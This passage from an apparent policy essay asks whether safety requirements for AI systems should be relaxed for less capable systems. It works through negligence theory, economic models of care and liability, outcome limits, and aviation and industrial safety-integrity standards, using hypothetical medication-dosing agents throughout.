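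These are good reasons not to punish people for what they could not help, but weaker reasons for lowering a safety standard. Hart himself wanted courts to ask first whether the defendant had failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and only then whether this defendant could have taken them. On this view, incapacity can spare a defendant punishment, but it does not change which precautions were reasonable.

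In *The Negligence Standard*, a 2016 lecture, John Gardner denied that "ought implies can" limits who can be responsible for a failure. One of his examples is a new Home Secretary whose predecessor failed to deliver a report on time. The new minister could not have met the deadline, but still has to answer for the delay and deal with the consequences. This may be unfair, but it is not contradictory. Gardner also pointed out that people who say they did the best they could are offering an excuse, which they would not need if the failure were not theirs to answer for.

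The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Gardner quotes, takes the opposite view. He thinks it is reasonable to demand an action only if the person could have reached it by reasoning from their own beliefs and desires. Gardner replied that the fairness of a demand depends on what happens to people who fail to meet it. Condemning someone for a blameless failure may well be unfair, but expecting them to explain it usually isn't. This seems right, and it matters for AI because many safety requirements determine whether people may use a system, not whether anyone deserves punishment.

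### Luck, equality and trying

Tony Honoré gave a reason for making people answer for failures they could not avoid. According to a *Book Review* of his collected essays, his theory of "outcome responsibility" separates responsibility from fault. People are responsible for the results of their actions, even though luck partly determines those results. Honoré compared acting to placing a bet. He argued that because people take credit when their actions turn out well, they should accept responsibility when their actions turn out badly, provided they are capable enough to gain more than they lose over time. *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams, 2014) defends a narrower view that covers only bad outcomes.

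B's vendor earns money from the 9,992 orders in 10,000 that do no harm, so it cannot easily deny responsibility for the 8 that do. Honoré's proviso about capacity is important for a person who keeps losing and cannot stop playing, but it matters much less for a company, which can withdraw its product.

The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib argues from equality between the injurer and the victim. If the injurer's own abilities set the standard, one party decides how much risk the other has to accept. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, gives the example of a driver who overvalues reaching the beach early on a Saturday. Under a subjective standard, he could drive faster than everyone else. Likewise, if Menlove, the owner of the hay rick, had owed less care because he was a poor judge of danger, his neighbours would have had to take more care. Richard Wright, in a passage reproduced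 in *Breach of Duty in Negligence*, adds that people's security would then depend on the capacities of whoever they happened to meet. A patient's security would depend on which dosing agent the hospital had bought.

Ben-Shahar and Porat want courts to tailor the standard of care to each defendant, and they reject Weinrib's view that the injurer's costs are irrelevant. They argue that nobody can say which risks are unreasonable without considering what it would cost to reduce them. If a new technology made a precaution ten times cheaper, victims could surely expect injurers to take more of that precaution.

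This is a good objection to ignoring cost altogether, but it gives B's vendor little help. Ben-Shahar and Porat also hold that people who create above-average risks should have to do more, and B creates more risk than A under any given level of review. Their lighter standard for people who are less skilled at taking precautions could help B, but they acknowledge that it conflicts with some accounts of justice between injurer and victim. They also describe a partial version of their scheme that raises the standard for skilled and risky people and lowers it for nobody, and they think victims would clearly be better off under that version.

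A vendor might still argue that it tried. In *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (2001), Gardner treated the duty of care as partly a duty to try to avoid harm. Another legal philosopher, Ori Herstein, answered that the law requires reasonable conduct, whatever the person was trying to do. Someone who chases a ball into the road and looks both ways, but only because they want to find the ball, has still kept a proper lookout. By the same reasoning, someone who tries hard but acts unreasonably has not met the duty. Gardner later conceded that, strictly speaking, the duty is not to act as one would if one were not taking care, though he stood by the rest of his analysis.

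Herstein partly accepts the first premise. He thinks the duty of care applies only to people who can deliberately comply with it, which explains why the law exempts small children. He sees holding an adult to a standard beyond that adult's abilities as a departure that courts need to justify, for example by people's need to know what to expect from each other. So he gives no weight to "I tried" but some to "I am not capable of complying." But by capacity he means the ability to understand a rule and act on it, which the people who run a software company or a hospital have.

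### What "cannot" means

The second premise, that some systems cannot reach the fixed standard, depends on what "cannot" means. B doses the great majority of patients safely, so in one sense it can get any ordinary order right, but it cannot keep its rate of harmful orders down to 1 in 10,000. Even that limit depends on how people have set B up, as the earlier comparison of bare and engineered contexts showed. A vendor that says its system cannot meet the standard has usually shown only that the system cannot do so as currently built and run.

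It also matters when the inability began. Greenberg discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a driver forgets to check his brakes and later runs into the car in front. He is responsible for the crash because it resulted from his earlier failure to check, even if he could no longer have stopped in time. Similarly, when B writes an order for a patient with failing kidneys, it cannot avoid the mistake, but months earlier its vendor could have connected it to the patient's blood tests.

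The second premise does hold for some systems. A vendor may have gone out of business and left nobody able to retrain its model, or researchers may not know how to build a system that meets the limit. In these cases the argument depends on whether anyone else can comply.

### Who has to comply

The requirement in the dosing example applies to the hospital as the deployer, and the hospital has more options than B does. If L is the limit and r is the rate of harmful orders that reach patients, its duty is

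do not deploy the agent, or keep r ≤ L.

The hospital can always comply by not deploying B, so the requirement binds the hospital even if the first premise is correct and B cannot be improved. The same is true of the vendor if the law forbids it to sell B for unsupervised use.

Withdrawing B is often unnecessary. Besides adding pharmacists or asking the vendor to retrain B, the hospital can narrow its use. Suppose that 2,000 of every 10,000 orders are for patients with kidney disease, and that these orders account for 7.4 of B's 8 harmful ones. If doctors took over those patients, B would write 8,000 orders with 0.6 harmful ones among them, or 0.75 per 10,000. B would then comply without any review and without becoming more capable. (The hospital would still have to consider how safely the doctors treat the patients they take over.)

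Telling a person to stay out of an activity can be harsh. The Jotwell review notes that a fully objective standard stigmatises disabled people and tends to drive them out of normal life. Avihay Dorfman, whose paper the review discusses, found that courts relax the standard when they ask whether disabled people took enough care of themselves. He found no case in which a court relaxed it for a disabled person who had injured someone else.

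This objection does not apply to B, which has no ordinary life from which a rule could exclude it, but it may apply to the people who depend on B. If a strict rule removes a weak system from a place that has nothing better, the patients there are harmed.

### Excuses and permissions

A system's inability to meet a requirement can support an excuse or a permission. An excuse means that someone does not deserve blame for a past failure, but the requirement still stands. A permission lets the system keep operating at a lower standard, so it changes what people may do next.

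On Raz's account of responsibility, people answer for their lapses only within a "domain of secure competence", the range of things they can do easily and reliably. Greenberg suggests that remembering to check the brakes might fall outside this domain for a driver with the onset of dementia, if it had come to need superhuman effort. That would be a good reason not to blame him for forgetting, but also a good reason to stop him driving.

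Inability can also add to what people have to do. A blind person, for example, needs a cane when walking, and a hospital that knows B cannot recognise kidney disease has to protect patients with the disease some other way.

Excuses still matter for individuals. If a regulator prosecuted a pharmacist for missing one bad order in 1,250 at the end of a double shift, it would be right to ask, as Hart does, what that pharmacist could have done. It might be right both to acquit the pharmacist and to order the hospital to stop using B until it had hired more staff.

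### A failure nobody could foresee

Suppose Agent A has met the limit for two years. Then a hidden hardware fault corrupts its arithmetic, and 40 patients receive overdoses in one night. No test known at the time would have found the fault, and that might well be a defence to a negligence claim. CLIC's *Standard of care*, a guide to Hong Kong law, explains that a court judges defendants by the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

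The outcome limit applies regardless of what anyone knew, so the hospital breached it. Gardner discusses a similar case, in which a gas installer leaves a boiler poorly ventilated because of a fault in his equipment that he could not have known about. Gardner thinks the installer still has to account for what happened, and the hidden fault is his explanation. Whether he should also pay is a question of policy, and Gardner lists relevant considerations, including the size of the hazard, the gap in expertise between engineers and customers, and the availability of insurance and carbon monoxide alarms. By his account, a 2013 Act moved British law on gas work substantially away from strict liability and toward negligence.

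Most of those considerations favour making A's vendor pay, because it knows far more about its software than patients do and can insure against failures. Fines or prosecution would be harder to justify. Whoever pays, the hospital should switch A off until someone finds the fault, even though A has a good record and the vendor did nothing wrong. If the same fault returns a month later, neither the hospital nor the vendor can claim to be surprised.

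### A standard no existing system can meet

If the regulator lowered the limit to 0.1 harmful orders per 10,000, neither agent could meet it alone. Applying the earlier formula, reviewers would have to catch 80% of A's harmful orders and 98.75% of B's. The new limit would therefore allow A with fairly ordinary review and would probably rule B out. If no combination of software and review could reach the limit, the requirement would amount to a ban on AI dosing. People can obey a ban, so "ought implies can" is no objection to one. (Some laws deliberately demand what is not yet feasible.)

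The ban might still be a bad idea. If doctors write 5 harmful orders per 10,000, as in the earlier example, banning A, which writes 0.5, would leave patients with ten times the risk. That is a reason to revise the limit for every system in the same situation, not to exempt B while keeping the limit for A.

"Ought implies can" is a serious objection when people can neither meet a requirement nor avoid the activity it covers. A hospital might be legally required to treat every patient who arrives and to keep medication errors below a limit that doctors and software cannot meet, alone or together. It would then break the law whatever it did. Fuller's complaint would apply, and lawmakers would have to change one of the duties.

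### When the weak system is the only help available

Suppose a flood has cut off a small clinic, where a nurse is treating a patient with a severe infection. The nurse has a stock of antibiotics but no doctor, pharmacist or working phone. The right dose depends on the patient's weight and kidney function, and the only source of advice is B, running on a laptop. In an ordinary hospital, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid using B without review.

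The nurse should probably use B. Suppose that 2,000 of every 10,000 such patients would die without treatment and that treatment saves half of them. Suppose also that B does much worse than usual in these conditions and gives 50 of the 10,000 a harmful dose. Even if the dose killed all 50, using B would prevent about 950 deaths. A rule that required the nurse to wait would be very hard to defend.

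The permission comes from the lack of alternatives, not from B's weakness. If A were on the same laptop, the nurse would have no good reason to use B, although B would be exactly as capable as before. The lack of alternatives is part of the deployment situation, and the permission would cover any other system that was the best help available. So the case does not show that requirements should depend on what a system can do, although it may seem to. In the notation used earlier, the requirement is still R(d), with a different d.

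American law treats human emergencies in much the same way. Under Section 9 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, when a court judges whether someone was reasonably careful, one of the circumstances it considers is an unexpected emergency that requires a rapid response. In *Varying the Standard of Care in Negligence*, Nolan (2013) defends varying the standard in defendants' favour in some types of case, and thinks some ways of doing so are better than others. Basing the variation on the emergency is surely better than basing it on the defendant's incompetence, since a competent person in the same emergency gets the same allowance.

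The nurse still has to take whatever precautions remain possible, such as checking B's dose against the maximum printed on the package and having a doctor review the case once the phone works. The allowance covers the nurse but not B's vendor, which designed its product under no such pressure. It also does not cover a hospital that caused its own emergency. If the hospital dismissed its pharmacists in June to save money, their absence in July would not justify letting B work unreviewed, just as the driver's worn brakes do not excuse a crash he could have prevented by checking them.

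Permanent shortages are harder. A remote clinic may go years without a doctor, and its patients may be better off with B than with nothing. Ben-Shahar and Porat note that American courts have been willing to adjust the standard for medical institutions with fewer resources. Refusing any allowance would hurt the people the requirement is meant to protect. But if a shortage counts as an emergency indefinitely, the clinic and whoever funds it have less reason to buy A or pay for a pharmacist by video link. A regulator could let permission to use B expire each year unless the clinic shows it still has no safer option. The regulator should count a safer option as available if the health service could afford it, even if the clinic alone could not.

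## How each kind of standard affects the incentive to build safer systems

If a remote clinic may keep using Agent B, B's vendor also has less reason to build something better. A lenient rule for weak systems may do little damage this year but a lot over ten years. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for drivers and polluting factories. The results of their models depend on what an improved system is better at.

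### The economic model of care

In the usual model, an injurer (anyone whose activity could hurt other people) chooses how much to spend on precautions. If x is that spending, p(x) the probability of an accident and H the harm an accident does, the total cost to society is

x + p(x) × H.

The efficient level of care minimizes the sum of the cost of precaution and the expected harm. Another dollar of precaution would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm below that level, and less than a dollar above it. Economists generally think courts should require this level of care under a negligence standard. An injurer who meets the standard pays only the cost of precaution, and the victims bear whatever harm remains.

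Ben-Shahar and Porat, who want courts to tailor the standard to each defendant, use an example in which an accident does $100 of harm. A typical injurer can spend $6 on low care, $16 on medium care or $26 on high care, and the probability of an accident is 22%, 10% or 2% respectively. Spending plus expected harm comes to $28, $26 and $28, so medium care is efficient.

Injurers can differ from this average in skill (how much precautions cost them) or in riskiness (how likely they are to cause harm at a given level of precaution). Korsmo (2013) points out in *Lost in Translation* that a "good driver" could be good in either sense, and complains that legal economists have looked almost entirely at the cost of precautions.

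Safety competence, as defined earlier, includes both making precautions cheaper and making a system less risky. B's vendor does the first if it adds a screen that lets pharmacists check each order in half the time, and the second if it retrains B to write fewer harmful orders.

### Improvements that make precautions cheaper

In the skill example, a skilled injurer spends half the average amount to reach any given level of care, and an unskilled one spends one and a half times the average. The probability of harm depends only on the level of care.

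| Care | Probability of harm | Skilled: cost of care | Skilled: total cost | Unskilled: cost of care | Unskilled: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | $3 | $25 | $9 | $31 |
| Medium | 10% | $8 | $18 | $24 | $34 |
| High | 2% | $13 | $15 | $39 | $41 |

A court that tailored the standard would require high care from the skilled injurer and low care from the unskilled one. With equal numbers of each, the average total cost would be $23, compared with $26 if everyone had to take medium care. If abilities never changed, this would be a good argument for tailoring.

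But people and companies can acquire skill. When an unskilled injurer becomes skilled under the tailored standard, the total cost to society falls from $31 to $15, but his own spending rises from $9 to $13. He would therefore refuse the training even if it were free. Ben-Shahar and Porat acknowledge this problem and add that firms might prefer less skilled employees for dangerous work.

Under a uniform standard of medium care, the same injurer's spending falls from $24 to $8. Because the required care stays the same, he keeps the whole $16 saving, which equals society's gain.

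*The reasonable person standard* (Endres and Friehe, 2014) examines this conflict between using present abilities well and improving them. It models injurers who can invest in technology that makes precautions cheaper, and finds that the uniform standard may give them better incentives to invest. A tailored standard can therefore be better in the short run (static efficiency) but worse after accounting for investment (dynamic efficiency).

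Ben-Shahar and Porat's figures show how close this trade-off can be. If everyone starts unskilled and becoming skilled costs $10, nobody does it under the tailored standard, and the total cost is $31 each. Under the uniform standard everybody does it, and the total is $18 plus $10, or $28. If becoming skilled costs $14 instead, people still do it under the uniform standard because they save $16, but the total is then $32, which is $1 more than under the tailored standard.

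If training costs $10, the best result would be for everyone to become skilled and then take high care, for a total of $25. Neither standard produces this result. Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest that a court could produce it by requiring the care appropriate to the skill a defendant should have acquired, but they admit that the court would need a lot of information. In the case of B's vendor, it would have to work out which agent the vendor should have built.

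An injurer may also ignore the uniform standard and pay damages. If a court charges an unskilled injurer only for the extra harm caused by taking less than medium care, he can spend $9 on low care and expect to pay $12 in damages. That total of $21 is less than the $24 he would spend to comply. Becoming skilled now saves him $13 instead of $16, but society also gains $13, so he still has the right incentive. A vendor does not have this choice if a regulator can keep its product off the market.

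### Improvements that make accidents rarer

In the risk example, care costs every injurer the same, but at each level of care a safe injurer causes half the average number of accidents and a risky one causes 1.5 times the average.

| Care | Cost of care | Safe: probability of harm | Safe: total cost | Risky: probability of harm | Risky: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $6 | 11% | $17 | 33% | $39 |
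| Medium | $16 | 5% | $21 | 15% | $31 |
| High | $26 | 1% | $27 | 3% | $29 |

The tailored standard now requires high care from the risky injurer and low care from the safe one. A risky injurer who becomes safe saves $20, as his spending falls from $26 to $6. Society gains only $12, as the total cost falls from $29 to $17. He may therefore invest too much in becoming safer, though Ben-Shahar and Porat note that with other numbers he could invest too little.

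A uniform requirement of medium care gives him no reason to invest, because he spends $16 with or without the improvement, although society would gain $10 from it. If he could ignore the standard and pay for the extra harm, he would save $4 by becoming safe, and society would gain $14.

A serious weakness of fixed precaution requirements is that they don't reward vendors for building safer systems. If a regulator requires the same pharmacist review for dosing agents A and B, a hospital saves nothing on review by replacing B with the safer A. The hospital may still switch to protect its patients or avoid lawsuits, but the rule itself gives A's vendor no market advantage.

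Korsmo argued that a good driver can mean one who takes precautions more cheaply or one who has fewer accidents, and that the two meanings call for sharply different standards of care. He later showed that the distinction also matters for incentives to invest. A uniform standard can give better incentives than a tailored one if greater capability makes precautions cheaper, but worse incentives if it reduces accidents. Endres and Friehe's result therefore does not hold for every kind of capability.

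In his numerical example, skilled injurers (Ben-Shahar and Porat call them safe) cause one-fifth as much harm as unskilled ones who take the same precautions, and becoming skilled costs $7. Under an efficient tailored standard, an unskilled injurer spends about $9 on precautions and leaves about $10 of expected harm, for a total of $19. A skilled injurer has to spend only about $3.50 on precautions, but the $7 investment brings his costs to $10.50, which is more than the $9 he would spend if unskilled, so everyone stays unskilled. A uniform standard doesn't help, because becoming skilled would not reduce anyone's precautions.

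Korsmo proposes "over-tailoring", in which a court deliberately requires less care from skilled injurers than would be efficient if their skill were fixed. If the court lowers the standard just enough to make the investment worthwhile, a skilled injurer's costs fall to about $9 and the total cost to society falls to about $15.70. If the court lowers the standard much further, his costs fall to about $8 but the total rises to $17.90, still below $19. Some harm that would be cheap to prevent still happens, but society is better off because the injurer has become much safer.

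The lighter duty here goes to the better system. So a standard tailored to riskiness disfavours poor designs, whereas one tailored to skill favours them. A bad system will often be both unskilled and risky, and B's vendor would like a court to consider only the lack of skill. Ben-Shahar and Porat would have it consider both. They would require less of a precaution from someone who is bad at using it, but would count the resulting danger as a reason to require more of other precautions.

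### Limiting the risk that remains

A regulator that uses an outcome requirement doesn't have to decide who is skilled and who is safe. Suppose it caps the probability of harm at 11% and lets injurers meet that cap as cheaply as they can. The results below come from applying the cap to Ben-Shahar and Porat's figures, and they did not report these results themselves.

The outcome limit preserves an incentive to improve in both examples, which neither precaution standard does. In the skill example, low care leaves a 22% risk, so both injurers have to take medium care. Becoming skilled cuts the cost of that care from $24 to $8, a saving of $16. In the risk example, the risky injurer can get below 11% only with high care, which costs $26, while the safe one needs only low care, which costs $6. Becoming safe therefore saves $20.

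| Rule | Saving from becoming skilled (society's gain) | Saving from becoming safe (society's gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored precautions | –$4 ($16) | $20 ($12) |
| Medium care for everyone | $16 ($16) | $0 ($10) |
| Limit of 11% on remaining risk | $16 ($16) | $20 ($12) |
| Injurer pays for all harm | $16 ($16) | $12 ($12) |

The $20 saving is too large. An injurer who becomes safe also moves from high care to low care, so the remaining risk rises from 3% to 11% and the victims bear $8 more of expected harm. In general,

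injurer's saving = society's gain + increase in expected harm to victims.

The size and even the direction of this error depend on where the regulator sets the limit. At 15%, a risky injurer can comply with medium care, so becoming safe saves the injurer only $10, while society gains $14. At 3%, both types must take high care, so becoming safe saves the injurer nothing. These jumps occur because the example has only three levels of care. If injurers could choose any level, each would take just enough care to meet the limit. The harm to victims would then be the same before and after the improvement, so the injurer's saving would equal society's gain.

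Korsmo's example, where care varies continuously, fits this reasoning. At the lowest standard he considers, the skilled injurer pays about $8 of the $17.90 total, leaving about $10 of harm, the same as the unskilled injurer. A $10 limit on expected harm would therefore lead both injurers to take the level of care that makes the investment worthwhile. But society gains only about $1, compared with more than $3 under Korsmo's best over-tailored standard, because the skilled injurer uses most of his improvement to cut back on precautions.

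*Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2013) also supports the case for outcome requirements. It studies how courts should adjust the negligence standard when injurers or victims can adopt new technology. It concludes that the standard should depend mainly on the safety achieved, not on spending on precautions, so that whoever pays for an innovation receives its benefits.

An outcome limit gives vendors no incentive to improve a system that already meets it. Under the hospital regulator's limit of 1 harmful order per 10,000, A's vendor has no regulatory reason to reduce A's rate from 0.5 to 0.1 per 10,000, though a lower rate might attract more customers.

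Strict liability supplies this missing incentive. An injurer who has to pay for both precautions and harm will choose the combination with the lowest total cost. Becoming skilled then saves him $16 in the skill example, and becoming safe saves him $12 in the risk example, which is what society gains in each case.

Strict liability also performs better than negligence in some models of new technology. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, modelled roads shared by human drivers and fully autonomous cars. They found that strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers led to more efficient research investment than negligence did. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* examines "double-impact" innovations, which change both the cost of prevention and the probability of an accident. In its model, negligence is preferable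 if the innovation mainly affects the cost of prevention and the regulator acts as a "leader" (roughly, commits to a standard before firms respond). Otherwise, strict liability is preferable.

Many improvements to AI systems probably have this double effect. Better confidence estimates, for example, could help an agent avoid mistakes and help pharmacists decide which orders to check. But strict liability works only if victims can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay for it. A company worth $1 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a $50 billion accident than a $2 billion one. For very large harms, an outcome limit that applies before release seems safer than relying on damages afterwards.

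### Raising duties without lowering any

Under Ben-Shahar and Porat's "hybrid" regime, each injurer has to meet either the uniform standard or the tailored one, whichever is higher, so nobody's duty is lowered. Skilled and risky injurers have to take high care, while unskilled and safe ones have to take medium care.

One-sided adjustment, which raises the standard of care for skilled injurers but does not lower it for unskilled ones, is meant to avoid encouraging the wrong people to take part in a dangerous activity. Under negligence law, injurers who meet the standard do not pay for the harm that remains, so they engage in the activity more than they should. If a court lowers an unskilled injurer's duty from medium to low care, that unpaid harm rises from $10 to $22. The court would in effect give its largest subsidy to the people worst at preventing accidents. One-sided adjustment removes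 this subsidy while still requiring skilled injurers to take the precautions that are cheap for them.

It also preserves some incentive to improve. On the same figures, becoming skilled would save an injurer $11, cutting their costs from $24 to $13, while society would gain $19. Becoming safe would save them $10, cutting their costs from $26 to $16, while society would gain $8. The saving from becoming skilled is smaller than the $16 under a uniform standard, but under full tailoring the injurer would lose $4.

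The incentive can still fail near a boundary between standards. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's model, the efficient standard jumps from medium to high care once an injurer's costs are more than 20% below average. An injurer whose costs are 19% below average would pay about $13 for medium care, while one whose costs are 21% below average would pay about $20.50 for high care. The first injurer would therefore lose about $7.50 by becoming slightly more skilled. An AI developer close to a capability threshold has a similar reason not to declare that its model has crossed it. More levels of care, with smaller steps between them, would reduce this problem.

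Raising duties for risky AI systems is easier to defend than raising them for skilled developers. Extra review for B protects patients and gives the hospital a reason to switch to A. Imposing extra duties on A because its vendor is unusually good at safety could also prevent harm, but it reduces developers' incentive to become good at safety. Ben-Shahar and Porat also find adjustment for risk easier to justify in an important set of cases, partly because it narrows the range of risks victims face. In their example, victims face risks of 3% and 11% under standards tailored to riskiness, compared with 5% and 15% under uniform medium care. Tailoring to skill widens the range, from a constant 10% to either 2% or 22%.

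Baker and Parameswaran (2023), in *Reasonableness*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from a different model. They find that a planner should hold most people to a common standard, excuse the least able and never raise the standard for the most able. If the chance of an accident depends on whichever of a driver and a pedestrian is less careful, any extra care by the other is wasted. Neither knows how hard it is for the other to take care, so a skilled driver who takes great care will often waste much of it. A common standard reduces this waste by helping strangers coordinate, even if the court knows everyone's abilities perfectly.

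This is a good reason to doubt that better data about people would always justify tailored standards, but it gives little support for excusing weak AI systems. The result depends on the two parties' precautions being complements, meaning that each party's care is worth more when the other is also careful. In the dosing example they are closer to substitutes, because pharmacists matter most when the agent is bad, and a vendor's work on B is still useful when a patient cannot check the dose. Baker and Parameswaran also take the distribution of abilities as given, so their model omits the investment that a lenient standard might discourage. Their reasoning might apply better to agents from different vendors that pass work to each other, where one careless agent can undo the care of the rest. But they find that stronger complementarity narrows the group that should be excused, and that under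 some conditions nobody should be.

### From drivers to AI developers

In these models, the same party invests in safety and saves on precautions. With AI, these are often two different companies. Suppose that pharmacist review costs the hospital $20,000 for every 10,000 orders. Under the outcome limit, the hospital would save that amount if B became as safe as A. B's vendor gains only what it can add to its price. If the two split the saving equally, the vendor would not spend more than $10,000 on an improvement worth $20,000 to the hospital.

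Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market with one AI provider and several competing firms that build on its model. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, the firms negotiate their fees with it, and they can then pay for further safety training of their own. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest less than that because it does not get the full benefit. A minimum safety level raises investment whether the regulator applies it to the provider or the firms. A very strict minimum reduces their profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

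This result differs from the earlier backfiring model, in which a weak standard on specialists alone could make the technology less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. Since the prediction changes with such assumptions, neither model is a good basis for deciding exactly how strict a rule should be. Tsoy's model also covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

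Making the hospital pay may still be useful if it leads the hospital to watch the agent more closely. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that holding the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. Under their model, a hospital with no practical way to check B's orders would be a poor choice of defendant. They also find that the best division of liability between developers and operators may change as the technology develops.

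The incentive to improve also depends on the number of companies. The usual comparison of uniform and tailored standards assumes so many injurers that no single one can change the uniform standard by improving. But a few companies dominate advanced AI, so a large developer's improvement could noticeably raise the standard it will face next year. The "uniform" standard would then be partly tailored to that developer. Diamantis's combined injury rate had this property, since A's improvement lowered the benchmark once A was writing most of the orders. The prospect of a stricter standard does not always discourage investment, because a leading company might welcome one that costs its rivals more than it costs itself.

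A more serious difficulty is that the models generally assume that the court or regulator has the information it needs to apply the rule. AI developers produce most of the evidence about their own systems, and liability can give them reasons to produce less. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for liability in this field, but expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He therefore wants regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers look for risks properly. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, describes a related problem as "algorithmic defensive design". A developer of medical AI can design both the system's recommendations and the records on which the developer's liability will later depend.

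This weakens the case for the outcome limit as well. In the example, a vendor can comply with an 11% limit only by reducing the risk to 11%, but in practice it could appear to comply by measuring the risk badly. An outcome limit gives good incentives only if someone other than the vendor can check the result.

Insurance will not correct a badly designed standard either. Ben-Shahar and Porat point out that insurers base premiums on the damages they expect to pay, so they have no reason to demand more care than the law does, even from customers who could provide it cheaply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers advanced AI, similarly treats the scope of liability as the limit on what insurers can regulate. If courts excused B for being weak, B's insurer would have little reason to ask for improvements.

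Developers also have reasons to improve that don't depend on the law, since customers will pay for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Korsmo makes a similar point about exercise. Becoming fitter may make people safer, but liability probably has little influence on whether they exercise, so a tailored standard would do little to discourage them. The same may be true of ordinary reliability in AI, where vendors compete for business. It is less likely to be true of harms to people who are not customers, or of failures so rare that buyers never notice them.

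Ben-Shahar and Porat's examples keep the harm from an accident at $100, so they cover safety competence but not hazardous capability. A new AI model may make fewer mistakes but be able to do much more damage. Suppose that an improvement turns a risky injurer into a safe one but triples the harm from each accident to $300. Under the 11% limit, he still saves $20 by moving to low care, while the total cost to society rises from $29 to $39. If the regulator instead limited expected harm to $11, the injurer would have to keep taking high care, so he would save nothing and the total would stay at $29.

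## Requirements fixed by where a system is used

Safety engineers have long based the tolerable probability of a failure on the harm it would do. They ask what would happen to people if part of an aircraft or a chemical plant failed, use the answer to decide how often the part may fail, and only then check whether a particular design meets that limit. The quality of the design does not affect the limit. Lawmakers have tried something similar for self-driving cars and other AI systems, though with much less precise limits.

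### One failure in a billion flight hours

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, sorts failures by their effects.

| Effect of the failure | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
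| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A failure that does not affect safety, such as a dead seat-back screen, has no limit.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A severe accident happens about once in a million flight hours.
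2. Faults in aircraft systems cause about 10% of those accidents, so systems should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, so each of them gets a hundredth of that allowance.

This gives

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

No step depends on how good a manufacturer is at building aircraft. But the third step is an assumption that regulators made because adding up every hazard was impractical. An aircraft with 500 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the intended risk. A fixed limit on each failure is therefore somewhat lenient toward complicated designs. The FAA expects more extensive analysis of complex systems but keeps the same limit on each failure. For a dosing agent, a single limit on all harmful orders combined would avoid this problem.

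The FAA requires more than meeting the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions, and a calculation that a failure is improbable does not count if experience indicates that it can happen. These extra rules matter because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets the limit. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

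That calculation is badly wrong if the channels are not independent. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes "common mode" failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. A hospital that ran two copies of Agent B and compared their answers would gain little protection, since both copies would miss the same patient's kidney disease.

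The FAA also limits how far a design can rely on the people operating it. A manufacturer can count on a pilot's response to a failure only if the response needs no exceptional skill or strength. The FAA does not think it is currently feasible to quantify flight crew errors. A regulator that took the same view of hospitals would be wary of the 90% catch rate in the dosing example, particularly if only the best pharmacists could achieve it.

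The hospital regulator could derive its limit the way the Concorde regulators did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it will tolerate 2 deaths per million dosing orders, and that one harmful order in 50 kills the patient. It can then allow 100 harmful orders per million, which is the limit of 1 per 10,000 used so far. On a ward with milder drugs, where one harmful order in 500 is fatal, the limit would be 10 per 10,000. Agent B, which gives 8 harmful orders per 10,000, could work there without review. The limit would be higher on that ward because its patients are in less danger, and it would be the same for any other agent.

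### Integrity levels

Factories and carmakers use a coarser version of this method. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems and their software, has four "safety integrity levels". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that engineers assign a level according to the risk a failure would pose, and that the level determines how well the system must perform and what its developers must do.

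Suppose a chemical tank would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the plant's owner can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. An automatic shutdown system then has to work at least 499 out of 500 times that the plant needs it. Level 2 covers failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so the shutdown system has to meet level 2. If the only shutdown system on sale fails 1 time in 50, the tank still needs the same protection, and the owner can add a relief valve or store less of the chemical.

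ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, bases the level on how severe an injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. The last factor, called controllability, concerns what the people around the system can do rather than the system's own capability, and the requirement is stricter when they can do less. For example, a fault that a driver could easily correct is more serious in a car with no driver.

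These standards suit machines that engineers can check piece by piece. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because AI components are hard to verify. A fixed requirement can therefore exclude a system that meets it, if there is no accepted way to show that the system does.

### Careful and competent drivers

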